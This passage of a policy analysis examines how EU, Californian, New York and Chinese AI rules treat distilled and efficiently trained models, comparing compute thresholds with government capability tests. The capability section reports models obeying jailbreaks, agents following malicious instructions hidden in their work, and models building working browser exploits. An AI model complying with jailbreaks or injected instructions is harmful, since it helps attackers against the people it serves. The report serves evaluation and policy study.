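The teacher for the R1 distillations was below every threshold except the broadest EU one. The treatment of synthetic data matters much more when the teacher is far above the thresholds. For example, a hypothetical flagship might have taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and have 500 billion active parameters. Training a student with 20 billion active parameters from scratch on 15 trillion tokens would itself take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating each token with the flagship would take about 10^12 additional FLOP, at two operations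 per active parameter.

| Who trains the student, and how | Flagship's writing (FLOP) | Student's EU total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The flagship's owner generates 1 trillion tokens and keeps them all | 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| The flagship's owner generates 10 trillion tokens and keeps 1 trillion | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| An outsider buys 100 billion tokens through an API | 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^24 |

The student in the second row is over the EU threshold, although its own training used less than a fifth of 10^25 FLOP, because the compute used to generate the discarded text also counts. The same could happen with the older form of distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities for every next token, since running the flagship over all 15 trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The annex does not discuss that method, but its general rule is to count everything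 that contributes to the model's capabilities, which suggests including this compute.

If the flagship's owner also trains the student, the lifecycle rule that joins R1 to V3 might cover the student too, because the Commission mentions distillation among the techniques that blur where one model ends and another begins. If the student belongs to the flagship's lifecycle, it is part of a systemic-risk model whatever its own compute total. If its separate pre-training run makes it a new model, the student in the first row is only in the broader tier. The second reading fits the annex better, since excluding the parent's training compute would achieve little if every student of the same company inherited its parent's tier. The Commission has not settled the point.

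In California and New York, the student is not a frontier model in any of the three rows. Even if a court counted the compute the flagship used to write the student's training text, the highest total would be an eighth of the threshold. The flagship still makes its owner a frontier developer, but frontier developers owe transparency reports only for new or substantially modified frontier models, so the owner could release the student without a report. If the owner instead made the student by cutting down the flagship's own parameters and training what remains, the student would be a modification of a preceding foundation model, and the full 5 × 10^26 operations would count toward the threshold.

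An outsider who distils through an API (an interface through which customers send requests to a model and pay by use) will have trouble doing the EU calculation. The annex makes no exception for text generated on another company's computers, so the outsider should count the compute used to generate it. But the compute per token depends on the model's active parameter count, which closed developers do not publish. In practice, this compute will rarely determine whether the student reaches 10^25 operations. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 100 billion tokens in the table cost $1 million. Bringing the same student to 10^25 would take about 8 trillion tokens, which would cost $82 million.

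### New York's dropped clause

The first version of New York's law, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), counted as a frontier model any model made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The compute cost covered only the final training run, at average published US prices for cloud computing.

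At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause would have lowered the threshold for distilled models to about a twenty-eighth of 10^26. The hypothetical student model above, which would cost about $2.5 million to train, would still have been below the threshold, but one costing twice as much would have been at it.

The clause would seldom have imposed duties on companies new to frontier models, because the bill had a separate $100 million spending test for developers. A company that distilled a rival's flagship model for $6 million would have made a frontier model without taking on any duties. The clause would mainly have affected companies that already made frontier models, by requiring them to prepare a safety protocol before releasing their larger distilled models too.

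New York's 2026 amendment dropped the clause on distillation, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that distilled models are not covered. That is a little too broad, because a distilled model whose own training exceeded 10^26 operations would still be a frontier model. But because the legislature deleted its rule on distillation, it is hard to argue that the teacher's compute counts in New York by implication.

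### Whether capability passes down without coverage

Critics of compute thresholds argue that a developer can avoid the legal duties by transferring a large model's capabilities to a small one. This is largely correct for California and New York. Anyone can train a student model on a frontier model's outputs, and the student falls outside both laws unless it inherits the teacher's parameters or is itself trained with more than 10^26 operations.

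In the EU, the argument is weaker against the teacher's owner, which has to count the compute used to generate the teacher's text. The owner could try to avoid this by publishing its synthetic data, since the annex excludes publicly accessible data, although the compute used for discarded samples would presumably still count. The argument is stronger against an outsider that buys a modest amount of text, or a company that briefly trains an open model to reason. The Commission can still designate a model in any of these cases, but it needs evidence of what the student can do and a provider to address the decision to.

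The annex doesn't explain why it excludes the teacher's training, but there are good reasons to do so. An outsider cannot find out how much compute went into a rival's closed model, so companies that distil from one could not comply with a rule that required the figure. Including the teacher's training would also make the total a poor measure of capability. A model small enough to run on a phone would have a total of 5 × 10^26 if it had learned from the flagship above, and the Act would presume that it matched the most advanced models in the world. There is also no obvious place to stop counting, since the teacher may itself have learned from another model, and much public text now comes from AI models.

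These are reasons not to add the teacher's whole compute, but they do not show that the student's own compute is the right measure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests adjusting for the compute that reusing a model saves, up to about a factor of ten. Counting the student's 1.8 × 10^24 as 1.8 × 10^25 would put it above the EU threshold but well below the American one. However, ten is an upper bound, so applying it to every model would overstate the compute of many. A regulator would also first have to know that a model was distilled. Composer 2's base model became known only because a developer noticed an identifier.

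In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

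## What capability tests show about models below the compute lines

The gaps left by the compute lines matter only if the models in them are roughly as capable as covered models. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, along with Epoch AI, have tested several of these models. GPT-4 is the natural comparison because it was the strongest model on the market in 2023, when the EU's 10^25 figure was new.

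### Scores and compute side by side

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, which Epoch AI publishes next to its compute estimates. For scale, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released eight months apart, differ by about 8 points.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
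| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 138 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

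DeepSeek-V3 scored 7 points above GPT-4 with about a sixth of the compute. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so V3 is only probably the better model. R1's range is entirely above GPT-4's. Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points above GPT-4 and level with Grok 4, which used an estimated 86 times more compute than Kimi. If the 10^25 line was meant to cover models as capable as GPT-4, it has not covered DeepSeek's flagships since at least R1.

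Matching GPT-4 is a low bar by 2026, so the gap to the current frontier matters more. Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of Epoch's resampled scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

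The gap between open and closed models may be longer than six months. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong essay, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions against trusting some private results, because testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may serve a degraded version.

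### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. It downloaded the 2026 models discussed here, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain their scores.

In September 2025, CAISI's first comparison tested DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 against four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark. It also solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models. The announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's instructions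 include assessing "adversary" AI, which gives it some reason to stress a Chinese lag. Two months later, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. Epoch estimates that model's training compute at 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU line.

The test of V4 Pro in April 2026 was more careful about choosing benchmarks. CAISI (2026) committed itself to nine of them, in five fields, before seeing any results. It then fitted a statistical model borrowed from school examinations, in which each AI model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ:

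probability that model *i* solves task *j* = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro got 800, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of tests:

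| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

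V4 Pro equals or beats Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics and science tests but falls well behind on the others, two of which a developer could hardly have trained for. The cyber score is partly imputed because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks. Based on the two sets of results below, I think eight months is the better estimate of the general lag, but it applies to the April preview, not the version DeepSeek released in August.

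GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model in June 2026, came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, then six months old. Z.ai had claimed a coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than V4 Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61. Some of GLM-5.2's apparent lead over V4 Pro may come from the choice of tests, since its results do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did poorly.

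### Cyber skills

The evidence on hacking is more detailed, and this is the area where open-weight models are closest to the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Of these tasks, 18 were for people with little security experience, 8 were for experts with ten years or more, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

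At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

UK AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also about seven months older and was not a frontier model even at release. The institute's headline range of 4 to 7 months therefore understates V4 Pro's lag on long attacks. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because a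 model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or the ability to plan over a long task.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on the same simulated network on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten. The two institutes take this to mean that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

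On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gives 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between reports means little. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

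A lag measured in months can hide this kind of gap when frontier models improve suddenly. In April 2026, UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in capability since it began testing, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It warned that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 the leading open-weight model. Epoch uses different tests, so this does not prove that the gap has widened.

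Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 but finds it less reliable, which tempers the more alarming readings of its capabilities. GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage of an attack but failed to finish it, and it solved nothing in either of the two suites that require long chains of steps.

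Shorter attacks on real software are possible, however. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker with the same model could have exploited the flaws before users were protected. GLM-5.3 is probably below the EU line. None of these tests shows a model causing harm on the scale of California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the Firefox result is the clearest sign that a model outside the stricter tier can be dangerous.

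### Capability, safeguards and compliance

Reports on Chinese models often fail to distinguish how capable a model is, how readily it refuses harmful requests, and whether its developer obeys the law. The September 2025 evaluation illustrates the difference between the first two. In the safeguard tests, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), against 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. In the capability tests, the DeepSeek models were behind the American ones.

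GLM-5.2 is more capable than R1 and also refuses more. It turned down most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without any openly malicious framing. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either, and V4 Pro occasionally refused, but not when UK AISI tried again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also contrasts GLM-5.2's capability with its safety, based on another evaluation.

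Refusals matter less for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the parameters can train the refusals away. A downloaded model also lacks the monitoring and filters that closed developers run around theirs. This makes the lag in months somewhat misleading. The institutes tested the American models' cyber skills with those filters switched off, but the public gets them switched on. A user with bad intentions may therefore get more help from an open-weight model six months behind the frontier than from the frontier model itself.

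There is much less evidence about biological and chemical weapons. CAISI's biology test records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were right, so a detailed but useless answer counts the same as a useful one. The test also does not measure uplift, which would require comparing how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help. GLM-5.2's 91 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, which includes graduate biology and chemistry, shows broad knowledge, but a multiple-choice test does not measure practical help. UK AISI warns against inferring anything about other fields from its cyber results.

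These test results are not evidence that any developer broke the law. The EU's broader tier requires DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot to have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, and the tests covered neither. Nothing in that tier requires a model to refuse requests, so a model below the compute line could answer 94 per cent of malicious requests and still be lawful.

### Capable models that fall outside

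The table sets the strongest tested models against the compute lines.

| Model | Training compute | Test result | EU stricter tier | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | One index point below Grok 4 | Outside | Outside |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | One index point above Grok 4 | Outside | Outside |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 before post-training | Level with GPT-5 | Uncertain | Outside |
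| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Level with GPT-5.2; with Opus 4.6 on cyber | Uncertain | Very probably outside |
| GLM-5.3 | Unknown, probably below 10^25 | 6 to 7 months behind on cyber | Probably outside | Outside |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | Two index points below Grok 4 | Probably inside | Outside |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown, very probably above 10^25 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 on cyber | Very probably inside | Probably outside |

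GLM-5.2's placement is a guess based on related models. Epoch estimates GLM-4.7's training compute at 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives no figure for GLM-5.1. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on Epoch's index, higher than any model in the earlier table, but Epoch gives no compute figure for it either.

Some closed models also fall below the American line. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, used two thirds of the compute that would make it a frontier model. OpenAI would not have to publish a transparency report for a model of that size.

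### The argument over compute as a measure

Critics say that a compute line misses efficient models, and the test scores support this. The line also captures some weaker models. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 but falls outside the stricter tier, which includes Llama 3.1 405B with a score of 129.

Lowering the line would not fix this. A line at 5 × 10^24 would cover Kimi K2.5, but it would also cover Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, 2024 models that score below 130, and still miss DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 146. Developers learn to get more from the same compute every year, so no fixed compute line can sort models of different ages by ability. Compute is a much better guide to ability among models of the same age and design. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and scores 14 points lower.

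Defenders of the EU's approach have three replies, the best of which is that a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need before training begins. Training takes considerable planning, including reserving computing power in advance, according to the AI Act's recitals, which the law firm Pinsent Masons cites. A benchmark score is available only after training, and it depends on how the tester runs the model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 would have been 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If the legal line were based on scores, a developer near it would have good reason to argue about the prompt or let its model do badly.

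The other two replies are that the Commission can designate a capable model below the compute line and can move the line. Both depend on the Commission acting, and regulators in California and New York have neither power.

### Designation as a remedy

A designation under Annex XIII of the Act would need evidence like the tests above. V4 Pro looks like the strongest candidate because a government institute finds it level with GPT-5, which Epoch estimates was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP.

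Whether that is enough depends on how one reads the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. If "most advanced" means the frontier at the time of the decision, a model eight months behind arguably doesn't qualify, and hardly any open-weight model ever would. If it means the level that the 10^25 line represented in 2023, nearly every recent flagship qualifies, including many that nobody considers a systemic risk. In practice, the presumption follows the second reading, since Llama 3.1 405B remains in the tier although newer models are far more capable. It would be odd to hold a model that the Commission has to designate to a higher standard than one that enters automatically.

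The market-reach criteria fit open-weight models badly. The presumption of high reach depends on registered business users, but companies can download an open-weight model without registering. NIST found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025, which suggests wide reach but does not show how many registered business users the models have. Weak safeguards do not help the Commission either, because the Annex XIII criteria cover a model's size, training, abilities and use.

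Timing is the larger problem. CAISI published its results on V4 Pro a week after DeepSeek had released the parameters. UK AISI stresses that such a release is irreversible, because nobody can monitor or withdraw the copies. A designation at that point could make DeepSeek assess risks and report incidents, and would bind its work on later versions, but it could not undo the release. For Kimi K3, the two institutes published their test before the planned release of the parameters. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the parameters by 27 July, and the test came out on 23 July. Four days is still far too short for a formal decision, so designation can come in time only if developers leave a longer gap or regulators test models before release.

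### The review of the 10^25 line

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, but the state of the art has also moved far beyond GPT-4, which is a reason to raise it.

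Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise the EU's compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

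In February 2026 the Commission listed the review among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note also shows that the Commission postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, presumably the ones that govern designation. By April it still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

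Three illustrative figures show what a higher line would release from the presumption, using the compute estimates already given:

| New line | Models that would drop below it |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | GPT-4, Pangu Ultra, GLM-4, Doubao-pro, Qwen3-Max, Composer 2, probably Mistral Large 4 |
| 5 × 10^25 | Also Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Composer 2.5, probably Kimi K3 |
| 10^26 | Also GPT-5 on Epoch's figure, and possibly Claude Opus 4 |

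If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the American figure, the presumption would still cover Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, and probably GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the models that dropped out would be old or well behind the frontier, so losing them would matter little. Mistral, France's leading developer, would leave the stricter tier, which may be part of the appeal for France. Open-source models that left the tier would also regain their exemption from the technical documentation requirements.

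Kimi K3 is the exception. It had the best cyber results of any open-weight model that the two institutes had tested by July, but a compute line at 5 × 10^25 or above would probably remove it from the tier, along with the much weaker Llama 3.1 405B. The Commission could keep K3 in the tier by designating it, but it would then have to justify including each open-weight model that now enters automatically, based on that model's capabilities.

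## What China's public filings cover

DeepSeek V4 Pro is a borderline case in the EU but not in China, because China's Interim Measures of 2023 have no compute threshold. Whether they apply depends on who can use the service built on the model.

### From a public service to a filing

Article 2 of the measures (official Chinese text) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide the public in mainland China with services that produce text, images, audio, video or other content. It applies regardless of the model's origin or the company's revenue. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, quotes the definition of a provider, which includes organisations and individuals that offer such a service through an API, so a developer that sells access to its model but has no chatbot can be a provider. The measures do not define "the public", so it is less clear whether they cover an API sold only to a few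 selected businesses.

A provider needs a filing only if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from older internet regulation, and rules from 2018 apply it to forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and any other service that gives the public a way to express opinions or can move people to act together. A chatbot fits this description less well than a forum, because each user talks to it alone.

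The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), seems to read the phrase broadly. In July 2026 it published filings for seven AI services that run on phones, listed in Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*. One is Samsung's Galaxy AI, which includes a photo assistant and a tool for cleaning up sound recordings. Samsung may have filed out of caution, but if the filing requirement could cover such an assistant, it could certainly cover a general chatbot.

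A provider that meets this test must carry out a security assessment and then file. The Guangzhou city government's guide to filing describes two procedures. For an algorithm filing, the provider submits a self-assessment and basic details through an online system within ten working days of starting the service. For a model filing, the provider applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes the application to the national office. If the application succeeds, the national office publishes a filing number.

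The measures mention only the security assessment and the algorithm filing. The regulator developed model filing in practice on that basis. Model filing is stricter than its name suggests, because a company has to complete it before launch. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime, which is closer to how it works. In the rest of this section, "filing" means the model filing, which is the one the CAC's published lists cover.

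### Internal use and the lighter registration

Article 2 also exempts organisations that do not offer generative AI to the public, including companies, universities, research institutes and industry bodies. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and publish a paper about it without filing.

Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a law-firm analysis of filing practice, applies the same reasoning to ordinary companies. A firm is in principle exempt if it installs a question-answering tool on a closed network for its employees, or if its staff use another company's chatbot. Data protection and trade-secret law still apply to what staff type into the chatbot. A firm that offers the tool to customers through an app or website may become a provider.

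That firm can use a shorter procedure, called registration, if it only calls a model that already has a filing. Local offices of the CAC handle registrations. Mondaq describes a filing as an account of the whole model, including its origin, training data, abilities and safety measures. A registration mainly identifies who runs the application, which filed model it calls, what it offers and who is responsible for its safety. Many companies assumed that they needed no further paperwork if they used a filed model. Mondaq describes one company that had built a question-answering function on a filed model's API. Its local regulator found during an inspection that it still had to register its own product.

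Writing prompts, connecting a document library or fixing the output format does not normally mean that a company needs a filing instead of a registration. Substantial training of the model might, but no public rule sets a threshold. Mondaq suggests considering whether the parameters changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially, whether the company controls the result independently and who answers for the output.

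The European Commission's criterion, a third of the original model's compute, is far more precise than the Chinese factors but would miss some changes that they cover. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with about 5 per cent of V3's compute. If another company had done the same and made the result available to the Chinese public, it would very probably have needed its own filing, because it would have changed both the parameters and the abilities of a model it now controlled.

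### The published totals

The CAC has published its list of filed services since April 2024 and updates it every month or two. The most recent notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (CAC, 2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications at 31 October 2026. *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) gives the earliest totals, and *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (Xinhua, 2025) gives the total for March 2025. *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) covers the end of 2025. Mondaq's analysis gives the figures for April 2026, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (Yicai, 2026) those for June, and *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (ABC Color, 2026) those for August.

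| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| August 2024 | 188 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 (calculated) |
| March 2025 | 346 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings ran at about 30 a month in early 2026 and at 60 or more from May. Registrations rose faster, from about 24 a month to 112. Enforcement is a likely reason for both increases. In April the CAC began a national campaign against abuses in AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a target of its first phase. According to Mondaq, the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in that phase. That total covers many kinds of violation, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing. Still, the two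 lists together hold 2,200 entries, so a product's absence from them is weak evidence that nobody offers it.

Each total since April 2026 equals the previous total plus the new filings, so either no service has left the list or the CAC does not deduct the ones that close. According to ABC Color, the totals match neither the number of models in China nor the number of companies. Xiaomi, for instance, has at least two entries for phone services, and a company that runs five models behind one chatbot may have a single entry.

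### What an entry shows about a model

Each entry gives a model name, the company that filed, its province or city, and a number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). It does not include parameters, training compute or test results, and the name usually refers to a product or a family of models. Xinhua reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek was on the list, so the company had completed the procedure by then. It is unclear from this whether the entry refers to V3, R1 or an earlier model, or whether the regulator later examined V4 Pro.

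Outsiders can't easily tell how the list treats new versions. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded a change to the details of only one filed service. Chinese developers replace their main models several times a year, so there should have been many more changes if each replacement altered an entry. Either developers file important new models separately or, more probably, they release most updates under the existing filing number. In both cases, a filing from 2023 or 2024 gives very little information about the model the service uses today.

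For the other Chinese flagships the evidence varies:

| Family | Evidence of a filing | Link to the 2026 flagship |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Named on the list by March 2025 | None to V4 Pro |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | A "Doubao phone model" that the phone maker Nubia filed in July 2026 | None to ByteDance's largest model |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | Xiaomi's phone services HyperAI (July 2026) and miclaw (September 2026) | Neither entry uses the name MiMo |
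| Qwen, Kimi, GLM | Their owners run public chatbots in China, which require a filing | Inferred from the rule |

The entries for Xiaomi's phone services come from Yesky and from ET Net's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026). The families in the last row very probably have filings. Press reports named Z.ai (then Zhipu) and ByteDance among the first companies the regulator cleared, at the end of August 2023. Alibaba and Moonshot have offered chatbots to the public for years, and an unfiled service of that size would be an obvious target for the CAC.

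The name on an entry also may not show whose model a service uses. Apple Intelligence, the AI service on Apple's phones, was one of the seven entries that the CAC published in July. Yesky cites earlier reports that Apple would run part of the service in the cloud on Alibaba's Qwen. The CAC requires applications that are already online to show the filed model's name and number in a prominent place or on the product's information page. This disclosure is more useful than the list for finding out which model family a Chinese app uses.

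### Where the models fall

A small company that trains a modest model and opens it to the Chinese public as a general chatbot needs a filing, just as DeepSeek does. If the chatbot instead calls a model that has already been filed, the company only needs to register. The measures do not cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer them to the public in mainland China.

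The Library of Congress gives ChatGPT as an example of the services that China's generative AI measures are meant to regulate, in *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (2023). Under Article 20, if a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China can have other bodies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Apple's and Samsung's filings show that a foreign company can complete the filing procedure.

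On the natural reading of Article 2, releasing a model's weights for download is not by itself a service that produces content for the public, because the weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. The provider is whoever runs the model for the public. Moonshot put the full weights of Kimi K3 on the platform Hugging Face on 27 July 2026, according to UDN's *月之暗面Kimi K3全面開源 推動生態系布局*. K3's providers include Moonshot, through its own service, and Alibaba Cloud, which announced that it would offer the model through an API. The American companies that host K3 for customers abroad, such as Fireworks and Baseten, are outside the measures unless they also serve the public in China. A Chinese manufacturer that downloads K3 for its own engineers is exempt.

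A developer that publishes a model's parameters but runs no service might still have to make an algorithm filing. China's 2023 rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated text, voices, images and video) extend that duty to "technical supporters", which Han Kun takes to include companies that supply the underlying model. The duty makes sense for a developer that sells its model to a known app, but it fits badly with a laboratory that posts its model for anyone to download and may never learn which services use it.

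Foreign weights lead to the opposite result from foreign services. If a company in Shenzhen downloads Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large 4, installs it on its own servers and offers a public chatbot under its own brand, the provider is that company, not Meta or Mistral. According to Mondaq, a company running an open model that has no filing cannot normally use the lighter registration and has to consider a full filing. It would then have to describe the origin and training data of a model that another company trained and only partly documented.

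Earlier guidance was stricter. TC260-003, a technical document issued by the national cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, instructed providers building on someone else's base model to use one that had been filed. Under that instruction, the Shenzhen company could not have used Llama unless somebody had filed it. Mondaq's 2026 analysis treats the same case as a question of which procedure applies, so practice has probably become more flexible, though a company would be unwise to rely on that without asking its local office.

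| Case | Interim Measures | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own app | Apply | Filing |
| Small public chatbot on the company's own model | Apply | Filing |
| Small public chatbot that calls a filed model | Apply | Registration |
| Any model in a closed tool for employees | Do not apply | None |
| Kimi K3's parameters on Hugging Face | Probably do not apply to the release itself | Possibly an algorithm filing |
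| Public service in China on Llama 3.1 405B or Mistral Large 4 | Apply to the company that runs it | Probably a full filing |
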